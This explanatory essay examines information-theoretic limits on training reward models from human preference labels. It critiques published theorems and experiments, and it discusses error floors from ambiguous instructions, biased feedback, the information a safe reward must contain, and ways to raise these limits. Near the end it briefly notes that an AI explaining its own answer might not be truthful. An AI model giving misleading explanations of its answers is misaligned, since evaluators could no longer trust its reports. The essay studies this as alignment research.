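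A small example disproves another of his theorems, that optimizing a biased measure of value (the true value plus a bias) always leads to a worse result than optimizing the true value, unless the bias is the same for everything the model might do. Suppose three answers are worth 4, 2 and 0, and evaluators exaggerate every value by half. They see 6, 3 and 0, so the bias varies, but the best answer still ranks first and nothing is lost. If evaluators instead add 3 to the second answer because it is long, they see 4, 5 and 0 and choose an answer worth 2. A bias does harm when it changes which option ranks first. The published proof fails where it appeals to symmetry to turn an inequality into an equality.

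The experiments don't support the argument either. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs from a public preference dataset and tested them on 300 others. He compared the human-trained scores alone with a mix of those scores and a small language model's scores.

| Model | Accuracy, human labels only | Accuracy, best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9% | 45.8% |
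| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% | 46.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Reversing every choice of the worst model would give an accuracy of 60%, higher than any in the table. Flipping 40% of the human labels before training reduced BERT-tiny's accuracy only from 39.9% to 38.9%, which suggests that the model had learned little from the labels. These results probably reflect a fault in the setup and can't show that human feedback has a floor.

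In a further test on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 70% with the human-based score to 100% with the added evidence alone, but that evidence was the answer key, which was also used to measure accuracy.

### Limits that no amount of data removes

One of Rodriguez Dominguez's theorems does survive. It turns the ambiguity that arises when evaluators never notice a flaw into a minimum error rate.

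*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives a lower bound on a learner's error when two possible targets produce identical labels but disagree on a share D of cases. The learner behaves the same way whichever target is correct, so any answer it gives in a disputed case is wrong under at least one of them. Its error rates under the two targets therefore add up to at least D, and at least one of those rates must be D/2 or more, however many labels the learner receives.

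In Anahtarci's example, the instruction is to label comments as toxic or safe, but it doesn't specify whether sarcastic attacks count as toxic. Suppose these attacks make up 12% of comments, and annotators label them the same way whichever reading the developer intended. The trained model will then be wrong on at least 6% of comments under one of the two readings. Asking the developer one question, whether sarcastic attacks count as toxic, would resolve the ambiguity.

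Anahtarci also estimates D for an AI judge by counting how often the judge gives two or more labels a substantial probability. For a small Qwen model, the minimum error was positive with one wording of the instruction and zero with a paraphrase. The estimate therefore describes only one model and one prompt, and Anahtarci cautions that applying it to human readers would need separate evidence.

Whether a floor disappears can depend on a small detail of the feedback model. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is systematically biased on a share α of prompts. There are two possible sets of true values, which disagree about the better answer to those prompts, and the wrong choice costs γ. The worst-case expected loss after n labels is at least

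(γ / 4) × exp(−n × α × κ)

where κ depends on how strongly the labels lean one way. If 5% of prompts are affected and labels on them split 60–40, this floor halves with every 171 labels. Gaikwad also shows that a developer who can tell which prompts are affected could label only those. By his formula, about 115 labels would then reduce the expected loss to a tenth of γ.

This second result requires the labels to favor different answers under the two sets of values. But Gaikwad defines the bias so that evaluators favor the better answer under one set and the worse answer under the other. The better answer also changes between the sets, so the labels would be identical in both cases. The developer would then have to know whether the evaluators favor the better or the worse answer, not just where they are unreliable.

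The learner can also lose information that the labels contain. Xing gives an example in which answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but evaluators pay much more attention when comparing B with C. At one setting, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the standard reward model ranks B first because B's win rates add up to 1.28 and A's to 1.20. The model is again ranking by Borda count, but here the error comes from uneven attention instead of differing values.

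Xing measured how much information is lost by giving each option a single score, using 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. The best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for chance. This misfit is statistically significant but very small. It doesn't show that limited attention was the cause, because combining votes from different people and prompts could also have produced it.

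### How many bits a safe reward needs

The size of M matters a great deal in these calculations, and nobody knows how many possible targets a real developer has to tell apart. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the question from the other end. They ask how much information a reward function must contain about people's true preferences if a very capable agent is to optimize it safely. Their lower bound is

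information ≥ (1 / p) × KL(v ‖ b)

Here v is the lowest value that counts as safe, and b is roughly the value that results from optimizing an unrelated reward. The divergence KL(v ‖ b) compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. The remaining term, p, is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. When p is small, the reward has to identify many safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable.

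With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits. If each label carries 0.19 bits, that requires at least 12 million labels.

The calculation assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing known groups of outcomes to have equal value. They argue that the amount of information required would still be enormous, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But the values of different groups are still independent, whereas a reward model is meant to learn qualities that matter in every outcome. If accuracy is always good, a few labels about accuracy give information about all outcomes. The bound also applies to all the information the designer supplies, including text about human values in the pre-training data, so preference labels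 need not provide all of it.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a small amount of information about people's preferences can improve on uninformed behavior, provided the agent doesn't optimize the reward too hard. The penalty in RLHF for moving away from the reference model limits optimization in a similar way.

### Raising the limit

A developer can add evidence that doesn't come from annotators, such as a test run or a search for sources. The chain rule for mutual information shows what this contributes:

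I(U; label and check) = I(U; label) + I(U; check, given the label)

Suppose a label on a factual question is right 75% of the time, and an automatic check is right 90% of the time with independent errors. The label carries 0.19 bits and the check adds 0.41, for a total of 0.60. A check that copied the label would add nothing, and neither would an AI judge whose only information came from the same labels. Rodriguez Dominguez uses the chain rule to argue that independent evidence lowers the error floor, and removes it if the evidence completely determines the target.

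A lower floor on the error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. The check alone carries 0.53 bits, and adding the label increases the information. But when the two disagree, the check is more likely to be right, so the best decision is always to follow it, and the error rate stays at 10%.

A developer with several kinds of evidence can choose between them by how much information each adds. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) does this with written safety rules. It proves that, under its model of the hidden true preference, its method of selecting rules maximizes the mutual information between that preference and the resulting labels.

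Better-informed evaluators raise the limit at an earlier stage. In the two-summaries example, evaluators noticed the error 40% of the time. The table shows what happens if the developer helps them notice it more often, for instance by showing them a fact-check.

| Evaluators who notice the error | Labels for the accurate summary | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45.8% | 0.005 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
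| 60% | 54.2% | 0.005 |
| 90% | 66.6% | 0.081 |
| 100% | 70.8% | 0.129 |

A little help makes the labels less misleading but also removes their information. Labels that are correct 40% of the time are in principle as informative as labels that are correct 60% of the time, but a standard learner reaches the right answer only with the 60% labels. At 90% accuracy, each label carries about sixteen times as much information as at 40%.

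When an AI understands distinctions that its evaluators don't, helping them requires giving them extra information. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, studies a sender who can tell more situations apart than the receiver can. If the sender distinguishes five equally common situations and the receiver only two, the sender has to supply about 1.3 bits per step for the receiver to follow its intentions. An explanation that omits these distinctions can't close the gap, however well written it is. Nixon's model assumes that the sender's messages are truthful, but a developer can't assume this when an AI explains its own answer.

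The developer can also ask questions with more possible replies. A choice between two answers can carry at most 1 bit, a choice of the best of four at most 2 bits, and a ranking of all four at most about 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. *Beyond Labels* (2026) studies such ranking and selection questions and uses the information each reply provides to bound the number of questions needed. But a ranking takes longer to produce, and a tired annotator may order the last two answers at random, so a pilot should measure how many bits each format yields per minute of the annotator's time.
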